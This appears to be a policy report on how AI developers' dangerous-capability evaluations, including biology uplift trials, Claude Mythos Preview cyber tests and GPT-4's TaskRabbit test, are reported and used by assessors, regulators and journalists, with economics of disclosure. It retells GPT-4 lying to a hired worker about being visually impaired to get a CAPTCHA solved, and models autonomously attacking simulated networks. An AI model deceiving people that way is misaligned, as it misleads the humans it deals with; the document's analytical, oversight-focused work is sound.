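Anthropic acknowledges most of the trial's limits. It calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, in which an attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill usually learned by doing). It says it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model. Its experts disagreed about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less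 capable than the one it released.

### What the assessment made of the trial

Bengio and colleagues describe the trial in one sentence, as "a recently published real-world uplift study" in which AI systems without safeguards "provided substantial assistance" with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with internet access alone. They correctly report the missing safeguards and the comparison with the internet, and careful readers can tell from the word "proxy" that nobody acquired a weapon.

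"Real-world" is misleading, though, because the participants wrote documents, and Anthropic itself contrasts such trials with real-world scenarios. The sentence also omits the scores, the group sizes and the critical failures, and only the asterisk indicates that the model's own developer ran the study.

In the next two sentences, Bengio and colleagues write that earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. The Anthropic trial would have difficulty meeting the same standard, because its groups had only 8 to 10 people and Anthropic's account of the trial includes almost nothing about who they were.

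Elsewhere, the section cites the same system card for the claim that novices can find and make sense of relevant information faster with a model than with searches. But everyone in the trial had the same two days, and the published results measure the quality of the plans, not the speed of the work. The section ends more carefully, stating that controlled studies and new benchmarks "suggest" that models give substantially more help than the internet, and that larger studies are needed to confirm this.

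Bengio and colleagues had little else to cite. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and listed only Anthropic as having run such a trial. OpenAI had published a study in early 2024, but on much older models. If Bengio and colleagues had left out the Anthropic trial, policymakers would not have learned about the most relevant experiment available.

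### A laboratory trial with 153 people

Bengio and colleagues also mention an experiment on how much models help novices, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, whose results had not yet been published. This was apparently the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which was released on February 18, 2026, the same month as the assessment.

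Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resemble reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they use a virus that doesn't cause disease. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Nobody taught them the techniques. They had to find out which materials they needed and pick them from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

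The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is easily explained by chance.

| | Anthropic | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Carry out laboratory tasks with a harmless virus |
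| Participants | Outside contractors, in groups of 8–10 | 153 novices, 81% of them undergraduates |
| Time | Up to two days | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Control group | Basic internet resources | Internet, with AI tools blocked |
| Models | Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 | Any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI |
| Safeguards | Removed | Safety classifiers switched off |
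| Main measure | Average score on a rubric | Share of people who completed three core tasks |
| Result with models | 63% (Opus 4), 42% (Sonnet 4) | 5.2% |
| Result without models | 25% | 6.6% |

The two results look contradictory, but Claude Opus 4 was available in both trials, so a weaker model doesn't explain the difference. Hong's participants could switch between it and its rivals, and they also got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Safeguards probably don't explain the difference either. Anthropic used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, whereas Hong and colleagues mention only that the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests were off. Any remaining refusal training should have mattered less for harmless tasks than for a weapon.

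The difference in tasks explains more. A contractor can hand in a plan that a model largely wrote, but in a laboratory somebody has to carry the plan out, and a novice may not notice when the model is wrong. This was clearest in the DNA task, where the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see the techniques done.

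The participants also differed in how well they used the models. Hong's novices had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. But the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the others, so heavier use alone would not have closed the gap. Anthropic's contractors may have been more practised, but its account of the trial doesn't describe their skills.

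The two trials also measured success differently. A plan that covers half the necessary steps earns substantial credit on a rubric, whereas someone who completes two of three laboratory tasks counts as a failure on Hong's main measure. Hong and colleagues did find signs that models helped on measures that give partial credit. About 69% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. All of Anthropic's participants hit critical failures, so a strict pass-or-fail measure might well have shown no uplift in that trial.

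Finally, the laboratory trial was too small, because fewer people finished the core tasks than the 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group that the researchers had expected. As a result, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small handicap) to 2.62 (a large benefit). Anthropic's 2.53 falls within that range, but the two figures measure such different things that the overlap means little.

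Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had a fully equipped laboratory but didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, and newer models have come out since. Bengio and colleagues dismissed earlier uplift studies partly because newer models had quickly made them outdated, and by late 2026 the same objection applies to both of these trials.

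The laboratory trial isn't wholly independent of the industry either. The Frontier Model Forum paid for part of it and had a representative on its advisory board, which authorised publication, and staff from six AI companies helped with its design and operations. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the work began. Those precautions make it harder to engineer a favourable result, and they are the main reason to give this trial more weight than a company's account of its own model.

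### Results that are missing or uneven

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers report biological and chemical tests "with varying levels of detail" or withhold the results entirely because they are sensitive. They cite a proposed reporting standard on the varying detail. They add that most tests examine one tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several AI systems, so it is unclear whether the tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

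The system card for Claude Opus 4 shows both problems. Anthropic says it keeps some thresholds and results for these weapons private, although it shares the full assessment with its outside testers. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests for nuclear and radiological risks and gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and the public gets none of the results. This secrecy is meant to keep hazardous information from spreading, but it leaves Anthropic without the full evidence on nuclear weapons.

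A summary can't include results that were never published, and readers may not notice the omission. The chart comparing models with experts shows only the best published scores, so it leaves out any higher score that a company withheld. The warning about withheld results is in a separate passage on gaps in the evidence rather than in the chart's caption, so someone who copied only the chart into a briefing would miss it.

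### Claims and findings

Writers who state a company's result as fact lend it their own authority. They can instead attribute it to the company as a claim and leave readers to judge whether it's true.

A box in the section on biological and chemical risks reports company statements as claims, giving the company, policy, model and decision for each of three developers. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability and activated extra safeguards as a "precautionary approach", because it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would put Claude Opus 4 over its threshold. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and the company added mitigations.

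Citing company documents is sound here, because a company is the best source on its own decisions. It also preserves the weakness of the statements. "We could not rule it out" means that the tests failed to show the model was safe, not that they showed it was dangerous, and this distinction can be lost as others repeat the statement. A November 2025 update to the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had already relayed the three decisions. It cited the companies' documents for the protections that followed, but it cited the previous update for the statement that testing couldn't rule out misuse. A reader who wanted to check the tests would have had to go through an extra document first.

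The sentence about the uplift trial, by contrast, presents Anthropic's result as a finding without naming Anthropic as the source. A legislator who quotes it can truthfully attribute it to an assessment that over 100 experts worked on, although the evidence behind it is a set of plans from a few small groups. Bengio and colleagues could have kept the information and the caution in a sentence of similar length: "In a small trial by Anthropic, people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards wrote better weapons-acquisition plans than people with only the internet, but all of them made critical errors."

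## How legislators, regulators and journalists use published results

Unlike the scientists who write risk assessments, legislators and journalists often learn of an evaluation result second- or third-hand, from a news story, an official letter or the summary of a bill. Four results that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2023 and 2026 give some idea of what happens along the way. For each, the questions are whether officials could have learned the same thing elsewhere, what happened to the caveats, and whether the result changed anyone's decision.

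### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* described a test of whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The test was run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. In OpenAI's account, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether he was talking to a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal this. It then told him it had a vision impairment, and he provided the results.

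The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later released a six-page transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, which makes the model look much less independent. ARC had given the model a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. It had also given the model the specific task of hiring someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs. The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described each page to it in text.

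The worker opened the account without asking any awkward questions. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which presumably would also have failed. The model went back to the worker only after the researcher replaced this reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one puzzle, asked his question about robots, and solved a second. The CAPTCHA timed out before the model submitted the second answer, and the researcher ended the test.

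ARC supplied the false name, but the model made up the lie about eyesight itself, so the retellings were right about the most striking part of the story. Cox, reporting for Vice, quoted the exchange and OpenAI's closing line, and The Independent reproduced the dialogue in its coverage of the launch. Journalists working from the system card could not have known about the hint or the failed login, because OpenAI had left them out.

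Later retellings were even less accurate. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the test as an incident that harmed the worker and files it under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although ARC had set the goal. The blog post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* suggests that very few people read the transcript. OpenAI published one important caveat, that ARC had found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, but this was much less memorable than the story of the model pretending to be blind.

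Officials could not have learned about the test on their own, because ARC ran it on early versions of the model before release. ARC wrote that the example had received "more attention than we anticipated", but its effect on any particular rule or vote is much harder to establish.

### Biological weapons and the California report

The path from a company's result to a law is clearer in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models. His veto message objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of a later bill). He then convened a working group of experts, which published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June.

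In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that several of its biology evaluations showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The working group wrote in its final report that the evidence of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk had grown since the draft. It quoted OpenAI's sentence in full (*Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). It also pointed to the "capability jumps" that developers themselves were reporting, according to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*.

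The working group quoted OpenAI directly, which preserved the company's caveats that its models were only "on the cusp" of the ability and that "several" evaluations, not all of them, indicated this. The group's introduction to the quotation was firmer, referring to evidence that models contribute to weapons risks for novices, whereas OpenAI had described an ability its models were about to gain. The distinction turned out to matter, because the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices on its main measure.

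In September 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53, a transparency bill from the senator who had written SB 1047. They wrote that it "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and described it as much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final one later that month.

A legislator can therefore trace the evidence from OpenAI's biology tests, through the report, to a law. The new results reinforced a process already under way and did not necessarily produce the law, since Newsom had asked for the report before either disclosure and the working group had already published its draft. But the results gave officials information they could not have obtained elsewhere. Without it, the working group would have had to rely more heavily on public benchmarks and older uplift studies.

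### What Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one test in which Anthropic's staff asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

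Another test covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source software and scored the worst crash a model could cause on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

Anthropic also reported that the model had found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software first.

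Readers could check little of this at the time because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic withheld their details to avoid helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". They instead published a cryptographic hash of each withheld document, a short code computed from its text. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. Until then, readers can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

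The claim of thousands of severe flaws also depended on extrapolation. Outside contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them. Anthropic sent the most severe bugs for human review first, so those 198 may not have been typical of the rest.

### What the AI Security Institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had its own access to Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

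The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a long attack. One range, "The Last Ones", copies a corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems.

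The researchers warned that they had told the model to attack and given it a way into the network, and that the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They concluded that Mythos Preview could at least take over small, weakly defended networks by itself, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. With only 10 attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming the attempts were independent.

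In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 completions of "The Last Ones" could be chance on its own, but the first completion of "Cooling Tower" also suggests that the model improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Anthropic's first result, completing "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

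### How the caveats fared

Within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement, ministers, a regulator and several journalists had described the institute's first set of tests. The ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) did so in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to British business leaders dated April 15. Black (2026), of the communications regulator Ofcom, followed on April 21 with *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, a letter to operators of essential services. Press accounts included The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* and a sceptical article by Quinn for the technology site Digit.

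| Source | Description of the model | Warning about well-defended systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | "a step up over previous frontier models" | Yes |
| Kendall and Jarvis | "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model | No |
| Black | "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities | No |
| The Decoder | Took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts | Yes |
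| Computing | "unprecedented" attack capability | Not in the headline |
| Quinn | Powerful on isolated tasks, weaker on long attacks | Yes |

The two official letters omitted the main caveat, while two of the three news sites included it. The officials also described the same tests with nearly opposite adverbs. The institute had reported "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag challenges and "significant improvement" on the ranges, so each letter matches half of the findings. The institute's post does not use the word "unprecedented".

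The missing caveat did limited harm here, because the ministers' advice is sensible if a model can defeat weak defences, whether or not it can defeat strong ones. They told businesses to install updates, get a basic security certificate and discuss the risk at board level.

Kendall and Jarvis were less careful with a second figure, writing that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously". The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives a much narrower estimate. It measures the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability under a fixed limit on how much text it can process. The institute had put the doubling time for this length at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since beaten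 that trend, and the institute said it was unclear whether a faster one had begun. Its estimates for long tasks depended on only six tasks of eight hours or more. A business leader reading the letter in April would have understood the figure as a general rule about AI progress, and would have had to wait until May for these details.

### What governments and financial authorities did

On the day Anthropic published its results, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks in Washington and warned them about Mythos. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs* reports that officials arranged the meeting at short notice, and that Anthropic had discussed the model's cyber abilities with the government before announcing it. Because the meeting took place the same day, Bessent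 and Powell were almost certainly acting on what Anthropic had told the government privately rather than on the published results.

Anthropic was not the only influence on Bessent. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that fears for the payment systems that banks use to send money also helped to alarm him. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings, which makes the summons look a little less dramatic.

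The Bank of Canada then met with Canada's big banks, according to Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay (2026), in *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*. They also report that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government's precautions included having Anthropic hold back a public release until officials had settled their questions. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, and that the company agreed.

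On May 15 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told British financial firms that frontier models already exceeded "what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber attacks. They asked firms to fix vulnerabilities faster and prepare for disruption, but a footnote said the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Ofcom's letter likewise referred operators to duties they already had. British regulators used the results to draw firms' attention to existing rules, which may well have been useful, rather than to write new ones.

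A regulator could also issue a warning without being able to examine the model. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve had no access to Mythos Preview for at least three months after it warned the banks. Other institutions used that time to start patching their systems, while the Fed depended on what Anthropic and others told it.

The clearest change of policy came in the United States, where President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 asking developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before other partners. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, writes that the administration had taken a more hands-off approach until Anthropic unveiled Mythos. Cameron (2026) also describes a change of stance in the headline *Trump’s new AI executive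 order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, and a briefing on the order from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) links to an article about Mythos.

The order was weaker than its earlier drafts. An early draft would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a May draft allowed 90 days. Trump refused to sign the May version because he thought it might make America lose its lead over China. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* quotes the White House as saying it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

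The American and British governments learned about Mythos Preview through private briefings and their own tests, so they did not need publication. Publication informed those without such access, including most banks, smaller regulators, journalists and critics who thought the claims exaggerated. Anthropic's April 2026 blog post probably also made it easier for the administration to justify reversing its position, though this cannot be tested. Under the resulting order, the National Security Agency and other agencies will use a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered, so outsiders will not see how a model qualifies.

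### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability, the top level in its own safety framework. Outsiders could not have determined this from the public product, but officials already had more vivid evidence from July's break-in at Hugging Face. The June order also let the government examine such a model before release if the developer agreed.

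*Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that both Democrats and Republicans raised worries about AI when Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee on September 15. Later that month, the White House signed a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies. Both events might well have happened even if OpenAI had said nothing about the classification, because the Hugging Face breach was recent and Mythos had already alarmed the financial authorities.

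A one-word rating such as "Critical" has a different weakness from the long account of the TaskRabbit test. Officials can repeat the rating accurately without knowing which tests produced it or how close the model came to the threshold.

### Results that changed little

Some alarming results drew much less reaction. Before Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). That was a fraction of Mythos Preview's later total, but far more than most human researchers find in a career. Anyone could use Opus 4.6, and the administration kept its hands-off approach.

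The biology warnings of 2025 also had an uneven reception, supporting new rules in California but making little visible difference to the White House. While California's working group was quoting them, Congress was considering a 10-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate eventually struck from a budget bill. Anthropic lobbied against the ban. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* describes the administration as a champion of deregulation for most of 2025.

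Mythos Preview may have received more attention partly because Anthropic withheld it. An official who doesn't know what a zero-day is can understand that a company has declined to sell its best product. The threat was also concrete, since banks could ask whether their own software was on the list. If this is right, a developer's costly action is more likely to persuade officials than its test scores are, even when the scores contain most of the information.

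### The publicity objection

Critics suspect that developers publish frightening results because fear is good for business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring officials into rules that would suit it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a few months later the administration was considering oversight much like what Anthropic had argued for. The results for Mythos Preview also came with an invitation for large companies to use the model, which Quinn called "much-hyped".

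The institute's tests are the best evidence against the claim that Anthropic invented or greatly inflated the ability. The institute found a large improvement on its own ranges, although only on undefended networks. Epoch AI explains that some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they were looking at benchmark results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger.

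The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't fit the events of spring 2026 well. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the two were fighting in court, so the administration had little reason to favour the company. OpenAI and Microsoft also praised the resulting order, which may mean that the whole industry was comfortable with a voluntary scheme.

The older GPT-4 case supports the critics more strongly. OpenAI left out the debit card, the researcher's hint and the CAPTCHA that timed out, all of which would have made its model look less capable. OpenAI may just have been keeping the story short, but the omissions made a clumsy, heavily assisted experiment look like a model outwitting a person.

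## Why a developer would publish some results and withhold others

A company that reports on its own product has reasons to leave out unflattering details, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4 test. Readers know this, so they have reason to be suspicious of whatever is missing. Economists have worked out when this suspicion is enough to make a seller disclose everything, but the conditions are strict, and AI developers meet only some of them.

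### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens when the owner of a used car knows whether it is good or bad (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't. Autor's lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004), give an example. Buyers would pay $2,000 for a good car and $1,000 for a lemon, while owners would sell for $1,600 and $800 respectively. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should be sold. But if half the cars are lemons, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars refuse that price, so only lemons stay on the market and the price falls to $1,000 or less.

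If only 40% of the cars were lemons, the average value would be $1,600 and the good cars would sell too. With many grades of car, the owners of the best cars can leave, which lowers the average value and the price, so the owners of the next best leave too. In Akerlof's own example, no car sells at any price, although buyers value each one 50% more than its owner does.

A developer that spends an extra year making its model safe is like the seller of a good used car. If customers and governments can't see the difference, it pays for the extra work while a careless rival enjoys the same reputation. Akerlof counted this kind of loss as a cost of dishonesty, which drives out honest businesses as well as cheating buyers. The problem lasts longer for danger than for usefulness, because a customer soon learns whether a model writes good code but will probably never learn whether it could have helped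 someone make a weapon.

### How silence can give a seller away

The owner of a good car would prove its quality if they had a cheap and reliable way to do so. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that when such proof exists, nearly every seller will use it, including those with poor products. Economists call this unravelling.

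Suppose that five developers have tested the safety of their models on a scale from 0 to 100 and scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The public knows the five scores, but not which developer got which. Each developer can publish its true score or say nothing, and each wants the public to rate its model's safety as highly as possible. The public gives every silent developer the average score of all the silent developers.

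| Step | Scores of the silent developers | Public's estimate for a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 |
| 2 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The developer that scored 10 can publish or not, because the public can now infer its score either way. These steps don't have to happen in sequence. If the public can follow the reasoning, it will treat silence as the worst score from the start, and the developers will expect this and publish.

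The argument doesn't depend on competition either. Grossman imagines a single seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who may be vague but may not lie. If he says a box contains at least six apples, a sensible customer concludes that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, a developer that says only that its model is below a capability threshold invites readers to assume it is barely below, so a developer whose model is far below it would do better to say how far.

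If this always worked, a law against lying would be enough, and a law that required disclosure would add nothing. It works under five conditions:

- The audience can check what the seller publishes.
- Publishing costs the seller nothing.
- The audience knows that the seller has the information.
- The audience reads silence sceptically.
- The seller wants to look good on one scale, and the audience knows which scale.

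### Can the audience check the claim?

Grossman's examples of checkable claims are the weight of a diamond and the number of oranges in a box. His example of an uncheckable one is a doctor's boast, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because "best" has no precise meaning. System cards contain both kinds. Once a model is on sale, its score on a public benchmark is nearly as checkable as the weight of a diamond. The claim that a model gives no significant help to a would-be attacker is more like the doctor's boast, and outsiders can't repeat the tests behind it without the developer's permission.

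Grossman proposes a warranty for products whose quality nobody can check in advance. If the seller promises to pay in full for any breakdown, the buyer is covered whatever the product's quality, and a seller who offers less seems to be hiding something. A warranty could work for a coding assistant that crashes, but not for a model that helped to cause a pandemic, because no company could compensate the victims and investigators might never establish which model had helped.

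AI developers have one reason for honesty that Grossman deliberately left out. He assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make conditions as favorable to deception as possible. Developers face the same regulators, journalists and large customers year after year, so a false figure that comes to light could do them serious harm.

### Is publishing free?

Writing up a test that the company has already run takes little work. The main drawback of publishing is what rivals, regulators, lawyers and, in some cases, attackers can learn from the results.

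Suppose that publishing harms each of the five developers as much as losing 15 points of reputation would. The developers with 70 and 90 still publish. So does the one with 50, because publishing leaves it with 35, compared with 30 if it stays silent. The one with 30 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 15, compared with the 20 that the public assigns to the last two silent developers. Unravelling stops there. If the harm were equivalent to only 5 points, everybody but the worst would still publish. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) makes this point in general terms and criticises the common belief that any cost of disclosure is enough to prevent full disclosure.

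In one model of disclosure, only the company knows how much publishing would cost it, so an audience can't tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news or just avoiding that cost. This fits AI developers well. Most readers couldn't judge, for example, how much it would have cost Anthropic to leave METR's report unredacted. Some details are also dangerous to publish, which can be an honest reason for withholding results or an excuse for hiding them.

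Withholding results can also hurt a company, and Bertomeu and colleagues allow for this by letting the cost of disclosure be negative. They fitted their model to managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings and found a substantial number of negative surprises. Managers would have kept these to themselves if each had faced the same fixed cost of publishing and cared only about looking good. A company may, for example, announce bad news because it fears a lawsuit over concealment. An AI developer likewise has a reason to be the first to announce a result that it expects an employee to leak, or a breach that it expects a victim to discover.

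### Does the audience read silence sceptically?

Unravelling depends on readers noticing that a result is missing and holding it against the company. A specialist who compares a new system card with the previous one may do this, but a legislator who reads a news story about the card almost certainly won't.

Shoppers seem to be poor at inferring low quality from a missing label. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on nutrition labels and reports that makers of healthier foods labelled them voluntarily, while makers of worse foods often didn't. When labels became compulsory, demand shifted. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled food, compulsory labels should hardly have changed what they bought.

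Even a perfectly sceptical reader has limited time. Milgrom considers a salesman who has many pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the rest is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer's five safety tests gave scores of 9, 8, 7, 3 and 2, and a minister's briefing has room for two. The minister sees 9 and 8 and correctly concludes that the other three are at most 8. But a rival with scores of 9, 8, 8, 8 and 8 would report the same two scores, so the minister can't tell the two companies apart. System cards of more than 200 pages don't help readers who see only the summary.

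### When nobody knows whether a test was run

The example of the five developers assumed the public knew that all of them had test results. In reality, a silent developer may never have run the test, and it can't easily prove that it didn't. Bertomeu and colleagues trace the analysis of this problem to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988).

Suppose that the safety of models is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each developer has a test result with probability *p*, whatever its model's safety. Let *t* be the public's estimate of the safety of a silent developer's model. A developer with a result above *t* gains by publishing it, and one with a result below *t* is better off silent. Two groups are therefore silent:

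- Developers without a result, who make up a share 1 − *p* of the total. Their average safety is 1/2.
- Developers with a result below *t*, who make up a share *pt*. Their average safety is *t*/2.

If the public's estimate is correct on average, it must equal the average safety of the two groups together:

*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

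*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

With *p* = 0.75, √(1 − *p*) is 0.5, so *t* = (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3. Out of 100 developers, 75 have results. The 50 with results above 1/3 publish them, and the other 25 stay silent. The public can't tell those 25 apart from the 25 that have no results, so it rates all 50 silent developers at 1/3. That is too high for the developers hiding bad results, whose average is 1/6, and too low for the untested ones, whose average is 1/2.

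| Chance that a developer has a result | Cut-off for publishing | Publish, out of 100 | Silent with a bad result | Silent with no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 96% | 0.17 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

As testing becomes nearly universal, the score below which developers withhold their results falls towards zero, and they return to publishing almost everything, but this happens slowly. Even when only one developer in 100 has no result, nine others can withhold poor results because the public can't tell them apart from the one that has none.

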